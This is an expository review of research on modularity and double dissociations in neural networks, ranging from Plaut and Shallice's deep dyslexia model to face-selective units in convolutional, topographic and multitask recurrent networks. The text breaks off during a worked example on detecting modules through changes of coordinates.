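Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, produced a double dissociation in a network without separate stores for different kinds of knowledge. Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder, caused by brain damage, in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" aloud as "ocean". These patients nearly always read concrete words much better than abstract ones. The patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, and DE read 70% and 10%. The one known exception, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and could read "evidence" and "applause" but not "milk" or "tree".

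The network read a word by going from its spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. Its 98 semantic units stood for features such as "living", "made of metal" or "has duration". Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, because people find it much easier to say things about a rope than about a role. They trained the network on 20 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role" or "tart" and "tact".

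Two sets of connections helped to produce a word's meaning. The direct pathway ran from the letters through ten intermediate units to the semantic units, and it produced a rough version of the meaning. The clean-up pathway, a loop from the semantic units to ten further units and back, then pulled this version over several rounds towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Such a stable pattern, which draws in nearby ones, is called an attractor. Both pathways handled every word, and nobody had assigned either to concrete or abstract words.

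After training, the network read all 40 words correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed connections at random from one place at a time, making fifty different lesions for each place and severity, and measured the percentage of words the network still read correctly.

| Connections damaged | Share removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
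| Direct: intermediate to semantic units | 10% | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| Clean-up: semantic to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Clean-up: semantic to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| Clean-up: clean-up to semantic units | 70% | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Damage to the direct pathway impaired reading of abstract words more than concrete words, as in patients PW and DE. Moderate damage to the clean-up pathway impaired reading of both kinds about equally. Severe damage to that pathway impaired reading of concrete words more, as in patient CAV, whose reading was also very poor at first.

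Plaut and Shallice explained this by the number of features. An abstract word activates so few semantic units that it hardly engages the clean-up loop, so it depends on the direct pathway. A concrete word engages the loop strongly, which lets the network repair a poor first version of the meaning, but a network that has lost most of the loop cannot do this. The undamaged network gives some direct evidence for this explanation, because concrete words drove most clean-up units close to 0 or 1, while abstract words left them near 0.5, where they contribute little. The explanation also suggested that the patterns for abstract words might be better organised by meaning before clean-up began, since those words relied more on the direct pathway. That prediction failed, because the patterns for concrete words were better organised throughout.

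The network also made mistakes like the patients'. Deep dyslexic patients tend to replace an abstract word with a more concrete one that looks similar. After damage to the direct pathway, the network read an abstract word as its concrete partner four times as often as the reverse (15.6% of errors against 3.9%). The network's advantage for concrete words was smaller than the patients', averaging 22 percentage points over lesions of the direct pathway, compared with 54 for PW and 60 for DE.

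In 1995 Plaut used this network to argue that a double dissociation does not require modules. He also looked at single lesions, because neuropsychologists often study single patients. According to the summary in Malharin and Magnuson's *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network* (2023), damage to the direct pathway mainly caused trouble with abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly caused trouble with concrete words, but random damage to either pathway could cause either problem. So if one damaged network was bad at concrete words and another was bad at abstract words, a neuropsychologist could not safely conclude that the damage was in different places.

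### Whether the pathways are modules

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They claimed that a network without modules shows only single dissociations when damaged, provided it is large enough to spread its knowledge over many units. Bullinaria explained the reasoning in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) and applied it to Plaut's network.

It starts with the total that reaches an output unit before it passes through the sigmoid. An output above 0.9 requires a total above about 2.2. Training pushes the totals for well-learned items far past that point. If a large network loses random connections and a fraction $\alpha$ of them remains, every total $S$ shrinks to roughly $\alpha S$, and the network still gets the item right as long as

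$$\alpha S > 2.2$$

An item with a total of 10 therefore survives until about 78% of the connections are gone, while an item with a total of 4 fails at about 45%. The network loses the weaker item first whichever connections the experimenter removes, so one group of items can be more fragile than another, but a second lesion cannot reverse the order.

Items have large totals if the network sees them often or if they follow a regular pattern, because training on one regular item helps the others. In Bullinaria's reading network, extra training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", while extra training on "pint" made it worse. The network learned the regular words first, and when it was damaged it lost them last.

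In a small network this reasoning breaks down. Bullinaria measured how much of the total at output $i$ comes from a single hidden unit $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the connection weight and $a_j$ is the hidden unit's activation:

$$C = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k}$$

If $C$ is well below 1, losing the unit barely matters. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, and other units cancelled the excess. Removing a single unit could then flip the answer, so that unit was in effect a tiny module. In a network with 100 hidden units, very few contributions were this large. According to Bullinaria, this is why double dissociations in some early, very small networks disappeared in larger ones. He thought modellers need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid the problem.

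Plaut and Shallice's network had only ten units in each of its intermediate and clean-up layers, which is probably part of why single lesions of the same pathway could have opposite effects. Layer size can't easily explain the averages over fifty lesions, though, because damage to the direct pathway hurt abstract words more at every severity they tried.

Bullinaria replied to Plaut that opposite losses should be expected from the network's structure, because reading concrete and abstract words depends to different degrees on the direct and clean-up pathways. He thought the only real disagreement was whether to call the pathways modules, and he suggested, half seriously, that everyone should stop using the word.

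The pathways are specialised only by degree, and neither is a module for one type of word, because damage to either affects both types. Removing 70% of the connections from the semantic to the clean-up units reduced correct reading from 100% to 28% for concrete words and to 43% for abstract words.

Two patients can show a double dissociation without any specialised parts if two tasks depend on a single shared resource in different ways, so that mild damage hurts one task more and severe damage hurts the other more. The mildly damaged patient would then do better than the other on both tasks. Plaut and Shallice's results don't have this pattern. With 25% of the connections from the letters removed, their network read 44% of concrete words and 21% of abstract words. With 70% of the connections to the clean-up units removed, it read 28% and 43%. Each damaged network did better than the other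 on one type of word, so differences in severity alone cannot explain the double dissociation.

Bullinaria also found an exception to the claim he had made with Chater. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular and irregular items, showing it the irregular ones about 30 times as often so that frequency roughly made up for irregularity. Light damage hurt the regular items more, and heavy damage hurt the irregular ones more. Removing hidden units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, and the right amounts of each produced a strong double dissociation in a network without modules. This took careful balancing, though some of that balance may arise naturally in languages, because irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often. Frequency also explains why damage hurt regular verbs more in Marchman's past-tense simulations, which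 presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often.

Bullinaria's exception depends on how the experimenter damages the network. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) reviewed studies that simulate brain damage and found that researchers had removed units, removed connections, rescaled weights or added noise, often assuming that these methods all have the same effect.

Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett (1998) argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that chance is a simpler explanation for some double dissociations. They trained a network with a single layer of 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged copies of it, each missing a different random 3% of its connections. The lesions were equally severe, but the scores varied widely, roughly in a bell curve. Some lesions spared irregular nouns and ruined regular verbs, and others did the reverse.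 Juola and Plunkett pointed out that neuropsychologists write papers about the unusual patients, who come from the ends of such a curve.

Their argument is strongest as a warning about small tests. The network had learned only 26 irregular nouns and got 20 right before the damage, so each noun gained or lost moved its score by five percentage points. They also chose the stage of training at which the network made the most errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. A larger or better-trained network would probably vary less. The classic contrast between regular and irregular verbs gave the least impressive result. Some lesions left irregular verbs clearly better off than regular ones, but none produced the extreme cases seen in the other comparisons.

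Chance does not explain Plaut and Shallice's averages, and Juola and Plunkett did not claim that it did. They agreed with Bullinaria that the sets of units in that network had different functions, so damage to each had predictably different effects. But they denied that this is evidence for different kinds of computation, because all the units process their input in the same way.

Malharin and Magnuson tested the idea in a network with less built-in structure, which had no hidden layer or separate clean-up units. The sounds of a word connected directly to semantic units, which also connected to one another. The researchers trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the connections from sound to meaning produced both kinds of deficit, in different copies, at every severity.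 Damage to the connections among the semantic units produced only trouble with concrete words. A partial division of labour therefore appeared even in this network, with the connections among semantic units again mattering more for concrete words, but the double dissociation came from damage to a single set of connections.

By then the original opponents had similar views on the inference itself. Chater later wrote that double dissociation is not generally reliable evidence about the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. Plaut had never argued that the location of damage doesn't matter. Farah had attacked the locality assumption, the idea that damage to one component leaves the others working as before. Her network with McClelland clearly violates it, since visual damage disturbed intact functional units. Plaut (1994), in *Parallel Distributed-Processing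 Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*, disagreed with her on locality and gave up only strong modularity.

That left the question of what should replace separate components. *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, also by Plaut, begins with the older view that the mind consists of discrete components, each with its own function, connected by pathways. His model of a rare naming disorder is structured differently.

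### Naming by touch but not by sight

People with optic aphasia have trouble naming objects they see, although they recognise them. One patient, JB, named 46% of objects correctly on sight. He could mime the use of 75% of the objects he saw, so he must have recognised most of them. He also named 75% of objects correctly by touch, so he had not simply lost their names.

Optic aphasia is hard to explain if the brain has a single store of meanings between the senses and speech. Damage between vision and the store should impair miming as well as naming, and damage between the store and speech should also impair naming by touch. Shallice therefore proposed separate visual and verbal stores, with optic aphasia as a broken link between them. But patients like JB usually have milder trouble with miming and with naming by touch too, and *Systematicity and Specialization in Semantics* (McGuire and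 Plaut, 1997) objects that Shallice's scheme would seem to need three separate injuries to explain this.

McGuire and Plaut suggested that naming is simply a more fragile task. Objects that look alike usually have similar uses, so a blurred impression of a cup is often enough to mime drinking. Names are arbitrary, so a slightly different input may require a completely different word. They trained a small network either to reproduce its input, an extreme case of a systematic task, or to turn each input into an unrelated random pattern. The network needed 50 passes through the training examples to learn the systematic task and 392 to learn the arbitrary one. After they removed 10% of the connections from the input to the hidden layer, it still got 87% of the systematic items right but only 3.7% of the arbitrary ones.

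They then trained a single network with inputs for vision and touch, outputs for action and speech, and 500 shared semantic units in between. Objects that looked alike had similar actions but random names. As in the small network, the systematic task, gesturing on sight, was easier to learn than naming on sight. Damage to the connections from vision to meaning is therefore more likely to impair naming than gesturing, even though no region of meaning is specialised. But activity in this network flows only from the senses through the semantic units to the outputs, so damage confined to the connections from vision cannot affect naming by touch, which JB also had some trouble with.

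Plaut (2002), in *Graded modality-specific specialisation in semantics*, kept the single semantic layer and the different inputs and outputs but gave each semantic unit a position. He also added a learning bias towards short connections, as Jacobs and Jordan had done in their what-and-where network.

Because of the bias, a semantic unit near the visual input comes to depend mainly on vision, and a unit near the speech output becomes more important for naming. Units at intermediate distances take part in several tasks, so specialisation changes gradually across the semantic layer, with no boundary between a visual and a verbal part.

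Plaut then damaged the connections from vision to the semantic units near the speech output. As in optic aphasia, the network became much worse at naming objects on sight than at gesturing on sight or naming by touch. Position and systematicity both contributed. Naming on sight relies on visual information reaching the region near speech, and the mapping from meaning to name is arbitrary, so it suffers most from degraded input. Gesturing can draw on other parts of the semantic layer, and touch has its own connections to the region near speech.

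The damaged network also reproduced a less obvious symptom. Like patients with optic aphasia, it was better at naming the action that goes with an object than at naming the object, because the action representations that the object evoked helped it find the word. It matched the patients from mild to severe impairment.

The model gives researchers good reason to think they do not need to choose between one store of meanings and several, but it does not rule out explanations other than a gradient. Farah suggested in 1990 that optic aphasia comes from partial damage to two pathways, one from vision to meaning and one from meaning to names. Naming on sight needs both pathways, while miming on sight and naming by touch each need only one. In simulations, damaging both pathways did more harm than the sum of the harms from damaging each one alone.

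The gradient also depends on the bias and the positions of the inputs and outputs, which Plaut chose before training. Within those limits, training determined what each semantic unit did. Plaut and Behrmann (2011) later described the brain's face-selective areas similarly, as regions that may be "optimized for, but not necessarily dedicated to," a particular function.

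## Faces, words and objects in one vision network

The fusiform face area is the usual test case in arguments about whether the brain has innate modules. This region on the underside of the brain responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other things, and the response is usually stronger on the right side. Damage to it can cause prosopagnosia, in which people fail to recognise friends or even close relatives by sight. Recognising faces matters a great deal to a social animal, so a region dedicated to it might well have evolved.

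The visual word form area makes that explanation less attractive. It responds to written words and lies in the left hemisphere, in almost the same position as the face area in the right. People with damage to it can still speak and write, but they read one letter at a time and take longer with each extra letter. The area cannot have evolved for reading, because writing is only a few thousand years old. Its response also depends on experience, since in people who read Hebrew it is stronger for Hebrew words than for English ones. If learning can produce a word area, it could in principle produce a face area too.

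### Words on the left, faces on the right

In *Complementary neural representations for faces and words*, Plaut and Behrmann proposed that one learning process produces both the face region and the word region. Faces and words have almost nothing in common as shapes, so units that learn both suffer interference. Recognising either requires fine detail, which the eye supplies only at the centre of vision. Reading also has to connect with language, which most people process mainly in the left hemisphere. Because the brain has to keep its connections short, word representations should form on the left, close to the units that handle central vision, and face representations should form mostly in the matching place on the right.

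They tested this in a network with two halves. Each half had 64 intermediate units and an input layer of 32 by 32 units, with one axis running from the centre of the visual field to its edge. The stimuli were line drawings of 34 faces, 40 three-letter words and 9 houses, each at nine sizes. The faces and words differed only in small central features, while the houses differed across the whole picture. Both halves connected to 83 output units, one for each face, word and house, but only the left half connected to a further 40 "language" units, one for each word. As in Plaut's model of naming, longer connections changed less during learning, and here this applied to the connections from the input to the intermediate units.

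After training, the network recognised everything correctly. Plaut and Behrmann then removed six neighbouring intermediate units at a time. Damage near central vision in the left half impaired word recognition badly and face recognition mildly. The same damage in the right half impaired face recognition most and word recognition less. Damage further out in the right half impaired house recognition most. This is a double dissociation between faces and words, but neither half was a module for faces or words, because both halves contributed to recognising each.

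Words ended up in the left half because the designers attached the language units there. Nothing in the design favoured the right half for faces, so faces moved there only because words were competing for the left. A network without language units would test this, since it should show no preference for either side.

Unlike a strict modular account, the model also predicts that people with prosopagnosia from damage to the right side of the brain should have some trouble with words, and that people who read letter by letter after damage to the left side should have some trouble with faces. Plaut and Behrmann report that three patients with prosopagnosia and four letter-by-letter readers fitted this prediction, and that the second impairment was always the milder one. Seven patients is a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with two fully separate systems.

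### A network without hemispheres

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, used a convolutional network, a standard design for recognising photographs, and left out the hemispheres, the language units and the preference for short connections. Each layer of the network consists of filters, and each filter detects one small pattern anywhere in the image. Every filter can use the output of every filter in the layer below, and nothing in the design separates faces from objects.

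They first trained networks on only one of the two tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects did poorly at recognising faces, and the reverse was also true, so the two tasks need different features. By the logic of the single-weight example, sharing weights between the tasks should hurt performance. They then trained another network on both tasks together. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, a follow-up that reused this network, lists the network's training categories as 1,714 individual people and 423 kinds of object, all in a single output layer with 2,137 options.

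To find out whether the combined network processed faces and objects separately, Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in each layer by how much removing each one increased the error on faces, and again by how much it increased the error on objects. They then removed the top filters from each ranking separately and tested both tasks. In the later layers, removing the face filters mainly damaged face recognition and removing the object filters mainly damaged object recognition. The early layers served both tasks. The network had therefore partly separated the two tasks after shared early processing, much like the brain, where the early stages of vision also handle every kind of image.

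Nancy Kanwisher, who co-authored the study and was one of the neuroscientists who identified the face area in 1997, argues that the brain has a separate face system because that is what an optimised solution looks like. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," she says in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*. The experiment shows that a face system can form without an innate plan for one, but it cannot show that the brain's system forms this way, since evolution and learning could both arrive at the same optimum.

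Dobs and colleagues repeated the experiment with other categories, including food and cars, and found that these also separated from objects, to varying degrees. This supports the general claim that training separates tasks with different demands, and it weakens the idea that faces are unique.

The single output layer complicates the interpretation. For each picture, the network had to decide whether it showed a face and, if so, whose. Removing filters that detect faces in general could make the network mistake faces for objects, and face recognition would then collapse even if the identity information were intact. So the separation may come partly from the need to tell faces from objects and partly from the need to tell faces apart.

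A vision network can learn to detect faces without seeing any in training. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes a network trained on the 662,619 images left after every picture containing a face was removed from a standard collection of photographs. This network told faces from other objects 86.5% of the time, against 93.9% for a network trained on the full collection. The pattern was similar when the networks had to tell individuals apart.

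This result is compatible with the poor face recognition of the object-trained networks because the comparisons differ. The network trained on the full collection had seen faces only by accident, in the background of pictures of other things, and had never learned to name anyone. Removing those faces made little difference. Dobs and colleagues compared object training with training on thousands of examples of identifying people, which is a much higher standard. General visual features seem to be enough for finding faces, but expert recognition takes training that produces different features.

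### Clusters in the wiring

If a network divides itself between two kinds of image, its connections might show the division. Filters for faces would connect strongly to one another and weakly to filters for objects, so a researcher could find the modules without showing the network any images. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020) looked for this kind of structure.

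They treated the network as a graph, with a node for every neuron and a link for every connection. The strength of a link, $A_{ij}$, is the size of the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, ignoring its sign. An algorithm then divides the neurons into $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ and tries to minimise the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

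The numerator $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave cluster $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all links attached to its neurons, counting links between two of them twice. The n-cut divided by $k$ is the chance that a link leads out of its cluster, if we pick a cluster at random and then pick one of its links, favoring stronger links. This chance is 0 if no links connect different clusters.

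Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles. During the second half of training they pruned the networks, deleting weak connections until 90% of all connections were gone. They split each network into four clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The table converts their average n-cuts into the chance of leaving a cluster. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

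| Training images | Dropout | Chance of leaving a cluster | Same, after shuffling | Networks more clustered than all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | no | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs | no | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| Photographs | yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |
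| Noise with random labels, memorised | no | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |

Most of these networks are only slightly more clustered than chance. Even in the best case, 43% of the link strength leaves the cluster, and Filan and colleagues call the networks rather monolithic in an absolute sense. The group's follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), uses "absolute clusterability" for the n-cut itself and "relative clusterability" for how it compares with the shuffles.

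The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for inferring functions from wiring. Those networks memorised 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. Such data contain no faces, objects or other natural subtasks to divide between modules, yet the networks clustered as much as those trained on clothing without dropout. Networks that failed to learn their random labels mostly did not cluster beyond chance, so clustering accompanies learning even when there are no separate functions to learn.

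Filan and colleagues also tested whether clusters form because different regions handle different kinds of input. They trained networks on mixtures of two image collections, chosen from digits, photographs and an artificial set in which the network had to count vertical lines. In some mixtures each collection supplied five of the ten classes, and in others both supplied all ten. If regions specialise by type of input, a network trained on a mixture should be more clustered than networks trained on either collection alone. Networks trained on digits and photographs were, but those trained on mixtures that included the lines mostly fell between the two single-collection networks in how clustered they were. The group considered the evidence ambiguous, though they suggested that the mixture of digits and photographs might be more representative because the lines are so artificial.

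This does not contradict Dobs and colleagues, because a network can have separate functions without separate wiring. Suppose a shared layer feeds two groups of units, one for faces and one for objects, and each group feeds only its own outputs. Each of the four sets of connections has a total strength of 10. Removing either group destroys recognition of its own category and leaves the other intact, so the two groups are perfect modules when measured by ablation.

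The same network looks less modular when measured by n-cut. Cutting it in two by function gives each half one group, that group's outputs and half of the shared layer. The links attached to each half have a total strength of 40, and 10 of that crosses to the other half because both groups receive input from the whole shared layer. The chance of leaving a cluster is therefore 25%, and it rises towards 50% as more shared layers are added underneath. The networks that Dobs and colleagues studied have a long shared trunk, so they could show a clean functional split but only weak clustering.

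The n-cut also does not account for activity. A strong link from a unit that is nearly always inactive counts as much as one from a unit that is often active, and two strong links that cancel each other both count in full. Two functions that use separable directions of the same units look completely mixed. Conversely, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that networks with separate parts did not always specialise.

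Filan and colleagues tested whether their clusters mattered in a network trained on images of clothing by removing the part of a cluster that lay in one layer. They counted a part as important if it held at least 5% of the layer's units and removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The drop also had to be larger than the drop from removing any of 100 random sets of the same number of units. Some parts passed this test, but many did not. The researchers measured only total accuracy, so the test can identify which parts matter but not what they do. Finding that out would require comparing accuracy on different kinds of input, such as faces and objects or digits and photographs.

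### Giving every unit a place

These networks have nothing that looks like a face *area*, because the order of filters within a layer is arbitrary and so a face filter has no location. To get areas, researchers have to give the units positions in space, and they call the resulting networks topographic. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, using Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a large pretrained model that takes in video, sound and text. They call the result Topo-Omni.

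After every layer they inserted a learned linear map that places the layer's activity on a two-dimensional sheet, and then a second map that undoes the first and returns the activity to the model. They put the sheets of all the layers together into one large sheet, with vision next to hearing and the language part above both. Training then added a penalty for disorder on the sheet. For each pair of nearby units, the training program computes how similarly they respond to videos, $r_{ij}$, and how close they are:

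$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\text{distance}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_{ij}, d_{ij})\big)$$

Adjacent units have a closeness of 0.5, and units four steps apart have 0.2. The penalty is 0 if similarity is perfectly correlated with closeness, and 0.5 if the two are uncorrelated. A second training term kept the model's answers close to the original model's, using 4,364 videos that the original model had captioned.

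The designers fixed the position of every unit, the order of the layers, the locations of vision, hearing and language, and the rule that neighbouring units should respond alike. The last rule does the same job as the neighbour rule in the self-organising map and the preference for short connections in Plaut's networks. They supplied no brain recordings or category labels, and training determined which units would respond to faces and where on the sheet those units would lie.

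AlKhamissi and colleagues then showed the model the videos that neuroscientists use to find areas in human brains. A cluster of 339 units in the vision part responded more strongly to faces than to other stimuli, and its responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. Clusters for scenes, objects, bodies and written words also appeared. The correlations with the brain were weaker for scenes and words (0.63 and 0.61) and not statistically significant.

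The preference for faces was reliable but small, with a d′ (the difference between average responses divided by their spread) of 0.36. If the responses follow bell curves, a face would produce a stronger response than some other stimulus only about 60% of the time. The cluster boundaries also depend on the researchers' choice to search only the vision part of the sheet, as neuroscientists search only the visual cortex. Without that restriction, they also found selective units in the language part.

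A version of the model with the same extra training but no spatial penalty reproduced the human response profiles about equally well, so the selectivity for faces did not come from the sheet. The original training on ordinary data had probably already produced it, and the penalty gathered the selective units into one place.

The spatial penalty could have little effect on performance because the second map undoes the first. The model can therefore, in principle, change its layout on the sheet without changing anything it computes, just as a layer of two neurons can rotate its functions away from individual neurons and back. The penalty pushes training towards a convenient set of coordinates. Performance was consistent with this. On a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, compared with 43.7% for the version without the penalty and 43.4% for the original model.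 Earlier topographic networks had often lost some accuracy.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part that were most selective for faces. The model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects barely changed. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects left face identification almost intact. When they pushed 15% of the face units towards their typical response to a face, the model labelled nearly every stimulus a face. The same push had much weaker effects in the clusters for other categories.

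Their method of suppression makes this weaker evidence for a face module than it first appears. They computed the average difference between the units' responses to faces and to everything else and subtracted it from the units' activity, rather than switching the units off. This changes the activity only along the direction that distinguishes faces, so any other function the same units serve could survive. The result shows that this direction matters for recognising faces and that the chosen units carry enough of it to control the answer. Testing whether those units do anything else would require full ablation of the kind Dobs and colleagues used.

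## Many cognitive tasks in one recurrent network

A network trained on two tasks can keep them separate or mix them. A network trained on twenty can also form modules that each do one step, such as holding a direction in memory, and reuse each module in every task that needs it. The modules would then correspond to computations rather than tasks. Neuroscientists have looked for such modules in small recurrent networks trained on the tasks monkeys perform in laboratories.

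### Twenty tasks and 256 units

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 of these tasks at once. In each trial, the network receives one or more directions on a circle through two input channels, which stand for different senses or features. A rule input, with one unit per task, identifies the task. In most tasks, the network must wait while a fixation signal is on and respond with a direction when it turns off.

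In the Go task the network has to point towards the stimulus, and in the Anti task, the opposite way. In a decision task called DM1, two stimuli appear in the first channel and the network has to choose the stronger one. In a delayed version, the stimuli appear one after the other, so the network has to remember the first. In a context-dependent version, stimuli appear in both channels and the network has to ignore the second channel.

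To find out which units were involved in which tasks, Yang and colleagues ran the trained network on many stimuli and computed the variance of each unit's responses within each task. A unit whose activity does not depend on the stimulus has zero variance. They then grouped units whose variances followed similar patterns across the 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters in their main example network.

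Lesions confirmed that the network relied on the clusters. Switching off one cluster mainly impaired the Anti task and its variants. Two others supported decisions about stimuli in the first and second channels, respectively. A fourth supported both the ordinary and the delayed decision tasks, so the network used some of the same units to compare stimuli whether or not it had to remember them. The clusters corresponded more closely to steps shared by several tasks than to individual tasks.

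For a pair of tasks A and B, a simple index compares the two variances $V_i$ of unit $i$:

$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{V_i(A)-V_i(B)}{V_i(A)+V_i(B)}$$

Fractional task variance (FTV) is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for a unit that varies only in task B, and 0 for a unit that varies equally in both. For Anti and DM1, which have little in common, nearly all units scored close to 1 or −1. For DM1 and its delayed version, some units varied only in the delayed task, but none varied only in DM1. The two context-dependent tasks each had their own group of units and shared a third group. Removing either task's own group ruined only that task, while removing the shared group harmed all the decision tasks.

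Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different designs and found that the activation function affected the number of clusters far more than anything else they varied. Softplus is a smooth function that never goes below zero and has no upper limit, while tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU, a similar function that sets negative inputs to zero, had more than five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh, or a version of tanh cut off at zero, had two clusters, the smallest number the clustering method could report. In the tanh networks, the activity of most units varied about equally in both tasks of a pair.

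The training schedule also affected how tasks shared units. When networks learned a smaller set of tasks one after another, with a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks relied on, most units took part in both context-dependent tasks. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks showed the same mixture, so the distinct clusters may not reflect how adult brains represent newly learned tasks.

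### Parts that belong to computations

Clusters of units show where a network does something but not how. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and studied the patterns that the networks' activity settles into. While the input stays constant, a recurrent network's activity usually moves towards a fixed point, a pattern that stays the same once the network reaches it. To remember a direction, a network can form a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The stimulus pushes the activity to a point on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus has gone.

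Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable structures dynamical motifs. In their simplest example, a network learned two memory tasks, pointing towards a remembered stimulus and pointing away from it. The network handled the stimulus differently in the two tasks, but from then on it used the same ring for both. It stored the direction of the *response*, so the memory step did not depend on the task.

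To decide whether two tasks use the same ring, they blended the tasks' rule inputs in steps of 5% and located the fixed points for each blend. If the ring shifted smoothly from one task's position to the other's, they counted one ring. If it broke up or jumped, they counted two. As they acknowledge, this method is better at showing that tasks share a motif than at showing that they don't, because a different path between the two rule inputs might have avoided the break.

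Driscoll and colleagues then computed each unit's variance for each period of each task (stimulus, memory, response) instead of for whole tasks. Units clustered by the kind of computation in the period. One cluster was active when the network responded from memory, whatever the task. When they removed it, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In the memory tasks, the damaged network still processed the stimulus normally and failed only at the response stage. The design did not encourage this clustering, since every unit could connect to every other. Much larger networks without any noise also shared motifs, so the sharing was not a way of saving space.

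Reusing what the network had already learned made some new tasks easy to learn. The researchers trained a network on every task except the one that requires pointing away from a remembered stimulus. They then froze all its connections and trained only the new task's rule input, a list of numbers, one per unit. The network learned the task quickly, and did about as well after training on only two tasks, one that required pointing away from a visible stimulus and one that required memory. Learning was slow and unreliable when none of the earlier tasks required pointing away. This method also helped less with tasks that had an unusual step, such as judging whether two stimuli have the same direction.

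Yang and colleagues had already found that sometimes no training was needed. Their network could do a delayed Anti task when they switched on the rule inputs for Anti and delayed Go and set the Go input to −1, which roughly means "Anti, plus whatever delayed Go adds to Go". Adding and subtracting rule inputs this way failed for the tasks that required matching two stimuli, so the network had learned to combine some of its parts and not others.

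The tanh networks are puzzling because they learned the same kinds of tasks, and tasks with similar steps should have gained as much from sharing. Driscoll and colleagues found that task periods resembled each other in much the same pattern in tanh networks as in the others. They concluded that the tanh networks had the same clusters, but in directions of the joint activity that did not line up with single units. This is a plausible reading of correlations, but they did not test it by damaging those directions. They linked the alignment with single units in other networks to activations that cannot go negative, although Yang's cut-off tanh networks, whose activations also cannot go negative, mostly lacked clusters.

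### A hierarchy of three kinds of module

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ran that test. They look for modules by first changing the coordinates in which they describe a layer's activity. If $h$ is the list of $D$ activations, they learn a $D \times D$ matrix $Q$ and compute

$$z = Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The new list $z$ contains the same information as $h$ because $Q$ can be undone. It has one block of numbers for function A, one for function B, and a residual block for everything else the layer represents. $Q$ belongs to one of three families, each of which allows different transformations.

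A *permutation* only reorders the activations, so $z_A$ is a set of actual neurons. If this is enough to separate the functions, the network has unit-level modularity. An *orthogonal* matrix ($Q^\top Q = I$) can also rotate the activity, as in the two-neuron layer whose functions lay along the diagonals. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) notes that rotation preserves distances and inner products, so the shape of the activity stays the same. An *invertible* matrix can also stretch and shear. Saha and colleagues limit its condition number, the ratio between the strongest and the weakest stretch, so that the map cannot amplify tiny differences without limit. Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each family contains the one before it.

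Shearing matters when two functions use directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a layer of two neurons writes function A along (1, 0) and function B along (0.6, 0.8). With strengths of 3 for A and 1 for B, the activations are (3.6, 0.8). A later layer can read both strengths exactly:

$$a = h_1 - 0.75\,h_2, \qquad b = 1.25\,h_2$$

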